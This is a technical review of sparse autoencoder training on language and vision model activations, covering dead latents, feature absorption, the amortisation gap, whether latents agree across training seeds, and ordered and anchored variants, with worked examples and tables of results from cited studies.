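Simon and colleagues measure the size of the mean μ by γ, its length divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For random encoder rows and roughly Gaussian data, the share of latents that ReLU keeps at zero on all of 100,000 inputs is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 4.26 is the largest fluctuation expected among that many inputs, in standard deviations. A similar formula gives the share of latents that never reach the top k.

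| γ | Always off because of ReLU | Never in the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |

Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK. Dead latents that fall outside the top k can recover during training as the higher-ranked latents shrink. Those that are always negative recover only as the bias b approaches μ, which can be slow. On synthetic data with high γ, 75 to 90 per cent of latents were still dead after two million steps.

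Subtracting the mean from the data before training largely removed the problem. On AlphaFold3, it reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start from 98 per cent to under 5. The SAEs in these experiments subtract b before encoding, so training on centred data is equivalent to initialising b at the data mean μ. Centring therefore changes the starting point without changing the loss function. At least in these models, a poor starting point explains most dead latents without assuming that training gets stuck in a bad minimum.

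Dead latents are a milder problem in SAEs trained on language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. But *Aligned Training* (2026), whose experiments use Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, reports about 20 per cent dead latents in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses synthetic data, describes apparently dead latents that still fire occasionally and are more common when the SAE is limited to about 15 latents per input. The suggested explanation is that training settles into poor local minima, but the frequency of these latents is only indirect evidence for that.

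### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues periodically resampled dead latents, giving them new weights that point towards badly reconstructed inputs. Gao and colleagues instead added a second loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the other latents.

Resampling can escape a local minimum because it changes a latent's weights in one jump. In the TopK version of the two-latent example, suppose resampling gives latent 2 the encoder row (1.1, 0) and the decoder row (1,0). Its activity on the input (1,0) is 1.1, so it displaces latent 1 there, and the squared error on that input falls from ½ to 0.01. Latent 1 is then active only on (0,1), and gradient steps turn its decoder row toward (0,1).

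Tang and colleagues tested resampling on 4,096-dimensional activation vectors from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained SAEs with 131,072 latents for 30,000 steps, with 4,096 vectors per step, or about 123 million vectors in all. The run that began resampling after 5,000 steps ended with a lower loss than the run without it, which they interpret as an escape from spurious local minima.

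The experiment does not establish that interpretation. Reviving dead latents gives the SAE more working latents, which should lower the loss whether or not the original run had reached a minimum. The evidence is one pair of training curves, without repeated seeds or a count of dead latents. Training also used only about one sixty-fifth as much data as Bricken and colleagues used, so the SAE without resampling may still have been improving. A better test would continue both runs until the loss stopped falling and compare SAEs with equal numbers of active latents.

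### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues use spelling to demonstrate feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some examples of its concept. For instance, a latent for words that start with S fails to fire on "short" because the latent for "short" already includes the starts-with-S direction. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds released by other groups. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, notes that the exceptions can look arbitrary, as when such a latent fires on 95 per cent of the relevant words and misses the rest.

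Tang and colleagues derive absorption from the way a latent switches on. Suppose a dog latent responds to four breeds with strengths 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and activates above a threshold of 0.4. Their construction shrinks the encoder row by 10 per cent, so the strengths become 0.81, 0.72, 0.63 and 0.45, and raises the threshold to just above 0.45. The weakest breed, say the border collie, no longer activates the latent. A new latent responds only to border collies, while the old one still responds to the other three breeds. They conclude that whenever an encoder can represent a general concept with one latent, some encoder can also represent it with one example absorbed. By their main theorem, the new pattern has its own partial minimum.

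The construction shows that absorption is possible, but not that training leads to it. It needs an adjustable threshold, but the formal model has no biases, and with plain ReLU, shrinking a latent never turns it off. The construction also doesn't compare the loss before and after absorption. Because the approximate loss covers only one feature at a time, it leaves out the case that matters most in practice, when a general and a specific feature are active together.

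In that case, the sparsity penalty alone favours absorption, because one latent aligned with a labrador's activation vector incurs a smaller penalty than separate dog and labrador latents active together. *A is for Absorption* and *SAEBench* both attribute absorption to this effect, which agrees with Dorrell's account of hierarchical features.

If absorption were only a point where training gets stuck, a better optimiser would reduce it. But if absorption lowers the loss, a better optimiser could produce more of it, and reducing it would require a different loss. The second explanation accounts for more of the evidence, because it also predicts whether the loss will rise or fall.

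### The encoder's share of the error

Even with a perfect dictionary, an SAE can compute the wrong codes. Suppose the decoder rows are (1,0), (0,1) and (0.71, 0.71), and every input is one of these directions at strength 1 or 2. The sparsest code always has a single active latent. For a ReLU encoder to produce it, latent 3 must have activity 1 on (0.71, 0.71) and activity 2 on twice that vector, so its bias must be zero. It must also be off on (1,0) and (0,1), so neither entry of its encoder row can be positive. But then it can't be active on (0.71, 0.71). No ReLU encoder can therefore give the right code for all six inputs, though a solver that treats each input separately can. TopK with k = 1 also can, because the correct latent's decoder row has the largest inner product with the input.

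*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder with one linear layer followed by a nonlinearity cannot recover all codes with up to K non-zero entries, where K is at least 2. The result applies when activation vectors have fewer dimensions than the code but enough for exact recovery to be possible. The encoder's shortfall is usually called the amortisation gap, because the SAE spreads the computation of finding codes over all inputs by training one encoder for them.

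O'Neill and colleagues also compared three ways of computing codes for GPT-2 activations, each with 16,896 latents: an SAE, an encoder with an extra hidden layer, and an iterative method that takes 100 steps for every batch. They scored interpretability by having one copy of a language model describe each latent from examples and another use the description to predict which new examples would activate it.

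| Encoder | Normalised error | Mean L0 | Dead latents | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer (SAE) | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| With a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative | 0.070 | 18.6, ignoring tiny values | 0% | about 0.6 |

The hidden layer improved both reconstruction and sparsity, even though it left twice as many latents dead, so the number of dead latents is a poor measure of solution quality. The iterative method performed worse than theory suggests, which was attributed to an unoptimised implementation.

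A better encoder may not be enough if the dictionary is already wrong. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data, then replaced the encoder with an iterative solver while keeping the dictionary. The solver failed to close the gap in recovering the true codes on new combinations of features, but it was nearly perfect when given the true dictionary. They conclude that learning the dictionary is the main difficulty. The encoder could still be responsible for the bad dictionary, because the decoder trains on the encoder's codes and can learn bad directions from bad codes. But classical dictionary learning, which has no such encoder, produced better dictionaries only at small scale and also failed when the number of features was large.

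Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, connect the shared encoder with absorption and dead latents. They found that increasing sparsity usually makes several such problems worse, and that optimising codes partly or wholly for each input reduces them considerably. This is good evidence that the encoder contributes, but it can't be the only cause of absorption, because the sparsity penalty favours absorption even when codes are chosen freely.

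Changing the encoder can also change the number of minima. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each latent, then adds random noise with that spread. Averaging over the noise smooths the loss. They reduce the noise from inactive latents before it reaches the decoder, so that different inputs can still use different latents. For a single data point and a decoder whose d directions are fixed and orthogonal, where only their scales are learned, they prove that this model has one minimum, apart from sign flips, whereas a comparable SAE can have 2^d.

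The 2^d minima come from the SAE penalty used in this comparison, an L1 penalty on the activity plus a squared penalty on the decoder's scale. When a latent contributes y to the reconstruction, and y is divided between activity and scale to minimize the penalty, the total penalty is proportional to y^(2/3). This function is infinitely steep at zero, so an inactive latent stays inactive however large the input is, even if activating it would lower the loss. Each of the d latents can be active or inactive, which gives 2^d combinations. If the decoder rows have length one, the penalty is λy and the loss is convex in this setting, with one minimum. The comparison therefore does not show that the SAEs in common use have exponentially more minima.

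On activations from a Pythia language model, the variational model had a lower error than an L1-penalised SAE (39.5 versus 46.2) and used fewer active latents (22.5 versus 38.2). The experiment doesn't separate the effect of smoothing from the other differences between the models.

### When training provably succeeds

O'Neill and colleagues' impossibility result covers every sufficiently sparse code. They point out that it is compatible with proofs that gradient training works for particular distributions of codes or from a good enough starting point.

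*Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra, 2015) proves that an algorithm started close to the true dictionary can approach it even though the loss is not convex. The algorithm computes codes with one linear layer and a threshold, using the current dictionary as the encoder, and then updates the dictionary roughly along the gradient of the reconstruction error. With a close enough start, the threshold usually finds the right active atoms and signs, so the average update points towards the true dictionary. The distance to the true dictionary shrinks by a constant factor at each step until a small error remains.

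The proof assumes that the atoms are nearly orthogonal and that their number is at most a constant multiple of d. Non-zero activities must have random signs and magnitudes bounded away from zero. The initial estimate of each atom must be within a distance of order 1/log d of the true atom, and a separate procedure finds such estimates. The number of active atoms can be at most of order √d/log d. For GPT-2 small, with d = 768, this is about 4, ignoring constants, whereas the SAE that O'Neill and colleagues trained uses about 36 latents per input.

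In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues use a closed-form analysis to find that the features learned by standard SAEs generally shrink or vanish instead of matching the true ones, unless the true features are extremely sparse.

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen and colleagues use a training algorithm that adjusts each latent's bias so that the latent is active on a chosen fraction of inputs, which also keeps it from dying. They prove that a simplified version of the algorithm recovers all the true features from random starting weights when the data come from their own statistical model, in which feature directions are drawn at random. The proof requires enough latents that, for every feature, at least one happens to start unusually well aligned with it.

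## Do separately trained autoencoders agree once their latents are matched?

If two training runs reach the same solution and differ only in how they number its latents, renumbering one SAE to match the other will make them agree completely. Any disagreement that remains after the best renumbering must come from something other than permutation symmetry. Researchers have found a good deal of disagreement even after matching, though the amount depends on how they train the SAEs and measure agreement.

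### Matching the latents

Researchers correct for differences in numbering by pairing each latent of one SAE with a latent of the other. They usually measure similarity by the cosine between decoder rows, which is 1 for rows that point the same way and 0 for rows at right angles. The table gives invented cosines for two SAEs, A and B, with three latents each.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
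| A1 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

These latents can be paired one to one in 3! = 6 ways. Pairing latents with the same number gives a total similarity of 0.30 + 0.90 + 0.40 = 1.60. The best pairing joins A1 to B2, A2 to B1 and A3 to B3, for a total of 2.10. It doesn't join A2 to its closest counterpart, B2, because joining B2 to A1 instead raises A1's similarity to its partner by more than it lowers A2's.

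The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying all n! of them, but its running time grows with n³, which is still slow for large SAEs. EleutherAI, a research group, reports that matching two SAEs with about 131,000 latents took eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory. A method that needs less time and memory matches each latent of A to its nearest neighbour in B, even if that neighbour already has a match. In the table, this would match both A1 and A2 to B2, which raises the mean similarity from 0.70 to 0.75 even though B has only one latent for the two of them.

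Many studies then count a latent as shared if its similarity to its partner reaches a threshold, often 0.7. In the table, two of A's three latents pass at 0.7 with either method. At 0.8, only A1 passes with one-to-one matching, but A1 and A2 pass with nearest neighbours. The mean similarity needs no threshold, but readers can't tell from a mean of 0.70 that one pair is nearly identical and another is poorly matched.

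A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. This is far closer than chance, since the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.16 with a given direction. But the two rows are not close to identical, because about half of each row's squared length is perpendicular to the other row.

### Different features from the same data

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. All runs used the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. They matched the encoder rows and the decoder rows separately, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in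 each.

Two such SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30 per cent. Matching latents by nearest neighbours instead of the Hungarian algorithm hardly changed the Pythia figure, so the matching method does not explain the disagreement.

An earlier blog post by EleutherAI on the same experiment gave 53 per cent instead of 42, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. The post explains the 0.7 threshold by noting that over 99 per cent of the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagreed had similarities below it. The latents with consistent partners had an average similarity of 0.72, and the others 0.33. Since 0.72 is barely above the threshold, many latents with consistent partners must still fall below it.

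Even with nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Paulo and Belrose found that a curve that levels off above zero fits the decline in this share, as SAEs are added, better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would never recur, though it is an extrapolation from nine runs.

The latents without counterparts tend to activate rarely, and language models explain them less well on average, but some have clear meanings. One responds to abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and its explanation predicted with 86.5 per cent accuracy where it would be active. The latent it was matched to in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

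### Width, sparsity and the L1 penalty

In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, agreement fell as the number of latents or k increased, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Earlier studies of L1-trained SAEs on GPT-2 had found that over 90 per cent of latents recurred, although those SAEs had fewer latents.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, confirm the difference between L1 and TopK with many more runs. For each latent of one SAE, they find the share of the other SAEs that have a decoder row with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. They call the latent stable if this share is at least 95 per cent, and unstable if it is at most 5 per cent. The table shows some of their results for SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. JumpReLU SAEs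 learn a threshold for each latent and set its activity to zero below that threshold.

| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

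The L1 penalty gives much better agreement but worse reconstruction. A TopK SAE with 32 active latents explains more variance than an L1-trained one with 91. Better agreement does not always require worse reconstruction, since JumpReLU matches the best TopK SAE in explained variance and has a third as many unstable latents.

The effect of width is less clear. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs diverge as they grow, but Gerasimov and colleagues found mixed results. When they increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share rose from 6.2 to 46.8 per cent on layer 7 of Pythia 160M, but fell from 21.9 to 8.8 per cent on layer 4 of GPT-2. Small differences between their figures mean little, because their paper reports both 9.8 and 8.0 per cent for the same TopK configuration in different comparisons. Part of the conflict may come from the matching rule. With nearest neighbours,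 each latent has more candidates in a wider dictionary, and a match in the decoder alone is enough.

### Why reported agreement varies

*Position* (2025) argues that interpretability research should prioritize consistent features, and reports high consistency for TopK SAEs. It compares seven types of SAE on Pythia 160M over the course of training. It measures consistency by the pairwise mean correlation coefficient, which is the average similarity between dictionaries after one-to-one matching. When the true features are known, setting k too low or too high lowers both this score and the SAE's alignment with those features. The paper therefore recommends using agreement between runs as a proxy for that alignment when the true features are unknown.

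Both papers used Pythia 160M, so the choice of language model does not explain why their conclusions differ. Part of the difference comes from how they measure agreement. If half of all pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the mean would be 0.80, suggesting strong agreement, but only half of the latents would pass a threshold of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder rows to match, which can only lower their count. Their results show that agreement also changes with width and training time, so SAEs that differ in these would give different figures even under the same measure.

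The experiments on GPT-2 show how much the definition and set-up can matter. In their main set-up, Gerasimov and colleagues find that a latent reappears in another run with an average probability of about 0.75. Two runs would therefore share about 75 per cent of their latents under their rule, far more than 42 per cent. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across seeds, which is a fair summary of the stricter measurements but not of all of them.

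### Stable and unstable latents

In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues use 96 TopK SAEs with k = 64, again trained on the same data in the same order. With this many SAEs, a latent counts as unstable if it reappears in at most 4 of the other 95, and as stable if it reappears in at least 91. About 38 per cent of the latents fall between these limits.

Unstable latents are active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44 per cent. Multiplying these rates by the number of latents in each group gives about 3 unstable and 38 stable latents among the 64 active on a typical token. Agreement is therefore higher among the latents active on a typical token than across the whole dictionary.

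To compare the importance of stable and unstable latents, Gerasimov and colleagues set the activities of some latents to zero and measured the damage to the reconstruction. They also put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because unstable latents are less active. This more than makes up for the difference, since by the average rates above, four unstable latents are together active more often than one stable latent. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage on both measures.

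Automatic explanations of unstable latents often describe spelling patterns, such as words that begin with "Tor", while those of stable latents more often describe phrases and grammatical roles, such as expressions of purpose like "so as to". The word "substring" appears in 38.9 per cent of the explanations for unstable latents and 11.3 per cent of those for stable ones.

A control experiment suggests that stability depends on what GPT-2 has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared. If SAE training alone produced the agreement, SAEs trained on the random-weight model should have agreed too.

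### Subspaces that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues find evidence that unstable latents fail to recur because other SAEs describe the same part of the activation space with different directions, rather than ignoring that part. The leading directions of variation among one SAE's unstable decoder rows can approximate another SAE's unstable rows nearly as well as the second SAE's own leading directions can. A linear classifier that separates unstable rows from the rest in one SAE works almost as well on another.

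The recurring region covers much of the space. The unstable rows fill roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions by effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors spreads over. An equal number of stable rows fills about 620. On average, a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59 per cent of the squared length of any set of rows, so agreement between subspaces is most informative for the few leading directions.

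To test whether this kind of ambiguity can cause instability, they built a synthetic example with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty have directions spread over the whole space, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each activation vector is the sum of eight features at equal strength. In TopK SAEs trained on these data, the latents for the 80 spread-out features recurred in nearly every run and matched the true directions. The latents for the 20 features in the plane recurred with a probability of only about 0.25.

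Such ambiguity is possible because any two independent directions span the plane, so many different sets of latents can represent the same points. But rotation within the plane cannot be the whole explanation. If an SAE had 20 rows scattered at random over a plane, any direction in the plane would have a 99.7 per cent chance of being within 46 degrees of one of them, and would count as a match at the usual threshold of 0.7. A match probability of 0.25 means the learned rows must also point partly out of the plane, presumably because they mix in other features. Gerasimov and colleagues claim only that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, not that it produces all those found in language models.

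### Ablating matched latents

Two latents can have similar decoder rows and still be active on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) therefore compares how matched latents affect the larger network. The experiments use DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision models that produce one vector for each small patch of an image. In each of three settings, Li trained five ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, sampled 128 latents from each, and matched every sampled latent with one in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

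For each pair, Li ablated one latent by subtracting its contribution from the activations, then ran the rest of the vision model and recorded the change in its output. Li did the same for the matched latent in the other SAE. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

| Model and layer | Latents | Active latents | Both cosines above 0.7 | Same effect |
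|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 79% | 70% |

Chance does not explain the successes. No latent passed when Li matched it with one from an SAE whose decoder rows stayed random, or when Li shuffled the partners among trained latents. Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but on layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with cosines that high failed.

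A short calculation shows why 0.7 is too low a bar for treating two latents as interchangeable. Let c be the cosine between their decoder rows, ρ the cosine between their activities over all inputs, and r the size of the second latent's activities relative to the first's. The squared difference between the vectors they add, relative to the first latent's own contribution, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

For fixed c and ρ, this quantity is smallest at r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². It can fall to ¼, the limit Li uses for the output, only if cρ is at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 cannot meet that condition even if they are active on exactly the same inputs. Applying the ¼ limit to this quantity mispredicted the full ablation test's outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

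An L1 penalty does not guarantee agreement. All of these SAEs had one, yet on layer 6 of DINOv2 only a fifth of the pairs had both cosines above 0.7. The SAE for that layer used 552 latents for each 768-dimensional vector, so its activations were not very sparse. Agreement was highest in the setting with the fewest active latents, but the three settings also differ in layer, model or width, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity.

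Li also used regression to test whether a weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents could replace a latent that had no good match. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 pairs whose two cosines were not both above 0.7, and the replacement worked for at most 11 of them. Recurring subspaces therefore do not imply that one SAE's latents are weighted sums of the other's. Two sets of rows can span the same subspace while ReLU switches them on for different inputs. However, this test used vision models, and nobody has repeated it on the GPT-2 SAEs whose subspaces recur.

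### Separate minima, flat directions or unfinished training

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the non-convexity of the loss, which creates many local optima. They add that TopK is discontinuous, which may make the problem worse. Their measurements are compatible with this explanation but do not establish it. Two runs could also disagree because they stopped before reaching a minimum, or because they reached different points in a flat region of equal loss, which even a convex loss can have.

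Unfinished training explains part of the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement increases with training time, and Gerasimov and colleagues extended the comparison from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8 per cent, while the share of stable latents was still slowly rising at the end. More training would therefore probably move some intermediate latents into the stable group, but it seems unlikely to remove the unstable ones.

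Several findings suggest that the loss is flat or nearly flat in some directions. With an unlimited k and no penalty, a TopK SAE becomes a linear autoencoder, whose codes can rotate without changing the error. Increasing k brings the SAE closer to that limit, and agreement falls. An L1 penalty removes this freedom to rotate, and agreement is higher with it. In the synthetic example, Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the unstable decoder rows with better estimates of the true directions and retrained the encoder. Reconstruction did not improve, so minimizing the loss did little to steer training toward the true directions.

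The ablations on GPT-2 suggest that any barriers between solutions are low. If two SAEs have the same stable latents and differ only in the unstable ones, one can move from the first to the second by fading out the first's unstable latents and then fading in the second's. With the codes fixed, the squared error is a convex function of the strength of those latents, so it never exceeds the larger of its values at full strength and at zero. The barrier is therefore no higher than the increase in error from removing the unstable latents, which was small. This bound is only rough for TopK, because exchanging the encoder rows can change which other latents are among the top k, and real SAEs also differ in their intermediate latents.

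Other findings are more consistent with separate minima. The latent for Supreme Court citations had no counterpart in the second SAE, and in Li's experiments even the best weighted sum rarely replaced a missing latent. This resembles the example with three inputs and two latents, where runs end at separate minima because they leave out different inputs. Runs would be most likely to leave out rare features, since omitting them adds little to the loss, and the unshared latents are mostly rare.

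Non-convexity alone does not predict how much SAEs will disagree. The L1-penalised loss is also non-convex and has at least as many reordered copies of each solution, yet under 1 per cent of latents were unstable in SAEs trained with it on GPT-2. TopK's discontinuity does not convincingly explain the difference either. JumpReLU is also discontinuous, because a latent's activity jumps from zero to its threshold, but it had far fewer unstable latents than TopK at equal explained variance. JumpReLU and L1-trained SAEs both have a sparsity penalty in the loss, which Gerasimov and colleagues suggest may partly account for JumpReLU's stability.

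Feature absorption might also explain why runs disagree, since they could absorb different exceptions into different latents. EleutherAI favoured this explanation in a blog post, but Paulo and Belrose later argued that absorption is not the main cause. With longer training or fewer active latents, absorption becomes more common but disagreement becomes less common.

Interpolation would test the competing explanations more directly. After matching two SAEs, one would average their weights in varying proportions and compute the loss at each step. In the running example, the loss is λ at both solutions, and halfway between them it is ½ + λ before matching and λ after. If the loss between two real SAEs stayed similarly flat after matching, they would lie in one valley despite their different features. A rise in the loss would show a barrier on the straight path between them. Ainsworth and colleagues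 merged ordinary neural networks by matching and averaging their weights in 2023, but none of the studies discussed here reports the interpolation test for SAEs. The closest experiment is by Gerasimov and colleagues, who built new SAEs from latents that recur across runs, but they selected whole latents and did not average them.

Even if there is a hump in the loss, a curved path that avoids it might connect the minima, as the path through a spare latent does. Averaging can also change which latents are among the top k, which could raise the loss even if the features match. L1-trained SAEs would avoid this top-k problem, and a search for low-loss curved paths could then show whether any remaining hump is a real barrier.

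## Which changes to training make the result repeatable?

The easiest way to make two training runs produce the same SAE, apart from rounding differences in the hardware, is to give them the same seed and the same data in the same order. But this agreement is not evidence about the network whose activations the SAE is trained on, because a run with another seed could still find other directions.

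Some methods make runs with different seeds agree by removing some of the freedom that the loss leaves open, but agreement alone doesn't show that the dictionaries describe the network. If every run had to use the same fixed list of random directions as its decoder rows, all the dictionaries would match perfectly and none would describe the network. Evaluations should therefore also measure something other than agreement, such as recovery of known features from synthetic data or performance on a task that depends on the features.

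### Ordering the latents

An ordered SAE removes the permutation symmetry by making earlier latents more important than later ones. The idea comes from nested dropout, introduced by Rippel and colleagues in 2014. Each training step picks a random ℓ, keeps the first ℓ entries of the code, and sets the rest to zero. Latent 1 must therefore be useful alone, latent 2 must be useful together with latent 1, and so on. Rippel and colleagues proved that, for a linear autoencoder with orthogonal decoder rows and no more latents than dimensions, nested dropout recovers the principal components in order of variance, much as the unequal L2 penalties of Bao and colleagues do.

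Matryoshka SAEs (Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) apply the idea to a few nested groups of latents, so latents within a group can still be swapped. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) ends a nested group at every latent. TopK first selects the active latents, and the loss then averages the error over all possible cut-offs.

In the running example with TopK and k = 1, suppose that (1,0) makes up 60 per cent of the inputs and that half of all training steps keep only latent 1. If latent 1 handles (1,0), those steps miss the other 40 per cent of inputs, so the loss is ½ × 0.4 = 0.2. If latent 1 handles (0,1), the loss is ½ × 0.6 = 0.3. The two orderings no longer have equal loss, and only the first is a global minimum.

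The worse ordering is still a local minimum. Each input activates one latent at strength 1 and the other at 0, so no small change to the weights can move an input from one latent to the other, and each latent already reconstructs its own input exactly. Ordering has turned an equally good permuted solution into a worse local minimum, and the starting weights still determine which of the two a run reaches.

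Ordering does not remove minima with different directions either. In the example with three inputs and two latents, a run with an L1 penalty can put its two latents in the best possible order and still omit the wrong input.

Wang and colleagues state a theorem that every global minimum of the ordered loss recovers the true dictionary, with its directions in order of frequency. The theorem assumes that the data are noiseless, that the codes are non-negative with at most m active latents, and that any 2m of the true directions are linearly independent. The proof relies on an earlier result that the dictionary is unique up to numbering and scale under these conditions, and uses the ordering only to settle the numbering. It therefore rules out by assumption the minima that matter most for repeatability, those whose dictionaries differ in more than numbering and scale.

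Even so, the theorem is too strong. Suppose two equally common inputs of length one have a cosine of 0.8, and half the training steps again keep only latent 1. If each input has its own latent, the loss is ½ × ½ = 0.25. A single latent halfway between them reconstructs both with a squared error of 0.1, whether or not the step keeps latent 2, so the loss is 0.1. With these cut-offs, merging the two features gives a lower ordered loss whenever their cosine is above 0.5. The proof misses this case because it assumes that adjusting the last latent can always reduce any error that remains. The order can also differ from the one in the theorem. For orthogonal directions that never occur together, the ordered loss ranks latents by frequency times mean squared strength, so a rare but strong feature can come first.

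The first experiment used synthetic data with 100 true directions in 80 dimensions. Five directions were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. The similarities in the table are mean cosines between decoder rows after one-to-one matching. The order score is the rank correlation between the positions of matched latents and true directions.

| Type | Similarity between seeds | Similarity to the truth | Order score | Squared error |
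|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

Matching ignores the numbering of the latents, so the ordered SAE did find better directions here. But its lower error is suspicious, as Wang and colleagues remark. An ordering can only restrict the solutions, so a TopK SAE could in principle have reached the same error, and its training must have stopped at a worse solution. The ordered SAE's training schedule may partly explain the difference. It starts with every latent active, gradually lowers k, and freezes the latents one by one from first to last. In a second synthetic test, with 32 directions in 16 dimensions, TopK, Matryoshka and ordered SAEs all reached a similarity of about 0.9 to the true directions when those directions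 were nearly equally common. The ordered SAE still had a better order score, but its error was higher than TopK's.

On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents and nine seeds, the positions of matched latents in two ordered SAEs have a rank correlation of almost 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for Matryoshka SAEs with fixed groups. The ordered SAEs reconstruct slightly worse, so the comparison uses checkpoints with similar losses. Over the whole dictionary, matched rows are less similar in ordered SAEs than in Matryoshka SAEs with either fixed or random groups. Only the earlier latents are more similar in ordered SAEs, and this advantage in similarity over random groups ends between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents on Gemma 2 2B, and at about the first 128 on Pythia 70M.

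On Pythia 70M, two ordered SAEs that start from the same weights but train on different text collections have an order score near 1 and a mean similarity of about 0.8. Much of this agreement comes from the shared seed, because the later latents hardly move from their starting weights. Few cut-offs include these latents, and their gradients are small. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the features hold across datasets.

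The same weakness affects a test in which Wang and colleagues insert latents from an SAE with 65,536 latents into one with 4,096. About 34 per cent of the inserted latents lower the error of the small ordered SAE, compared with 74 per cent for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per input. They conclude that the small ordered SAE misses fewer features, but an inserted latent from late in the ordering would also fail to lower the error if it had barely trained.

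### Anchoring some latents to known directions

In feature anchoring, which Tang and colleagues propose, the researcher chooses a direction for each of the first q latents before training and adds a penalty to the loss on the squared distance of their encoder and decoder rows from those directions. In the running example, if latent 1 is anchored to (1,0), the penalty is zero for the identity weights, while in the swapped copy each of latent 1's rows has a squared distance of 2. One anchor settles the order of two latents. With n latents, q anchors leave (n − q)! orderings of the rest.

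On the synthetic benchmark with 1,000 features, the anchors are a random subset of the true directions, and the score counts only the other features. Anchoring raises the share recovered from 84.9 to 87.6 per cent for a TopK SAE and from 84.8 to 89.4 per cent for a BatchTopK SAE. A ReLU SAE still recovers none, though its average best similarity rises from 0.205 to 0.246. These gains are small for a method that is given some of the true directions, and the results include no measure of variation between seeds. They do suggest that anchoring some features can help an SAE recover others, perhaps because fewer mixtures then fit the data.

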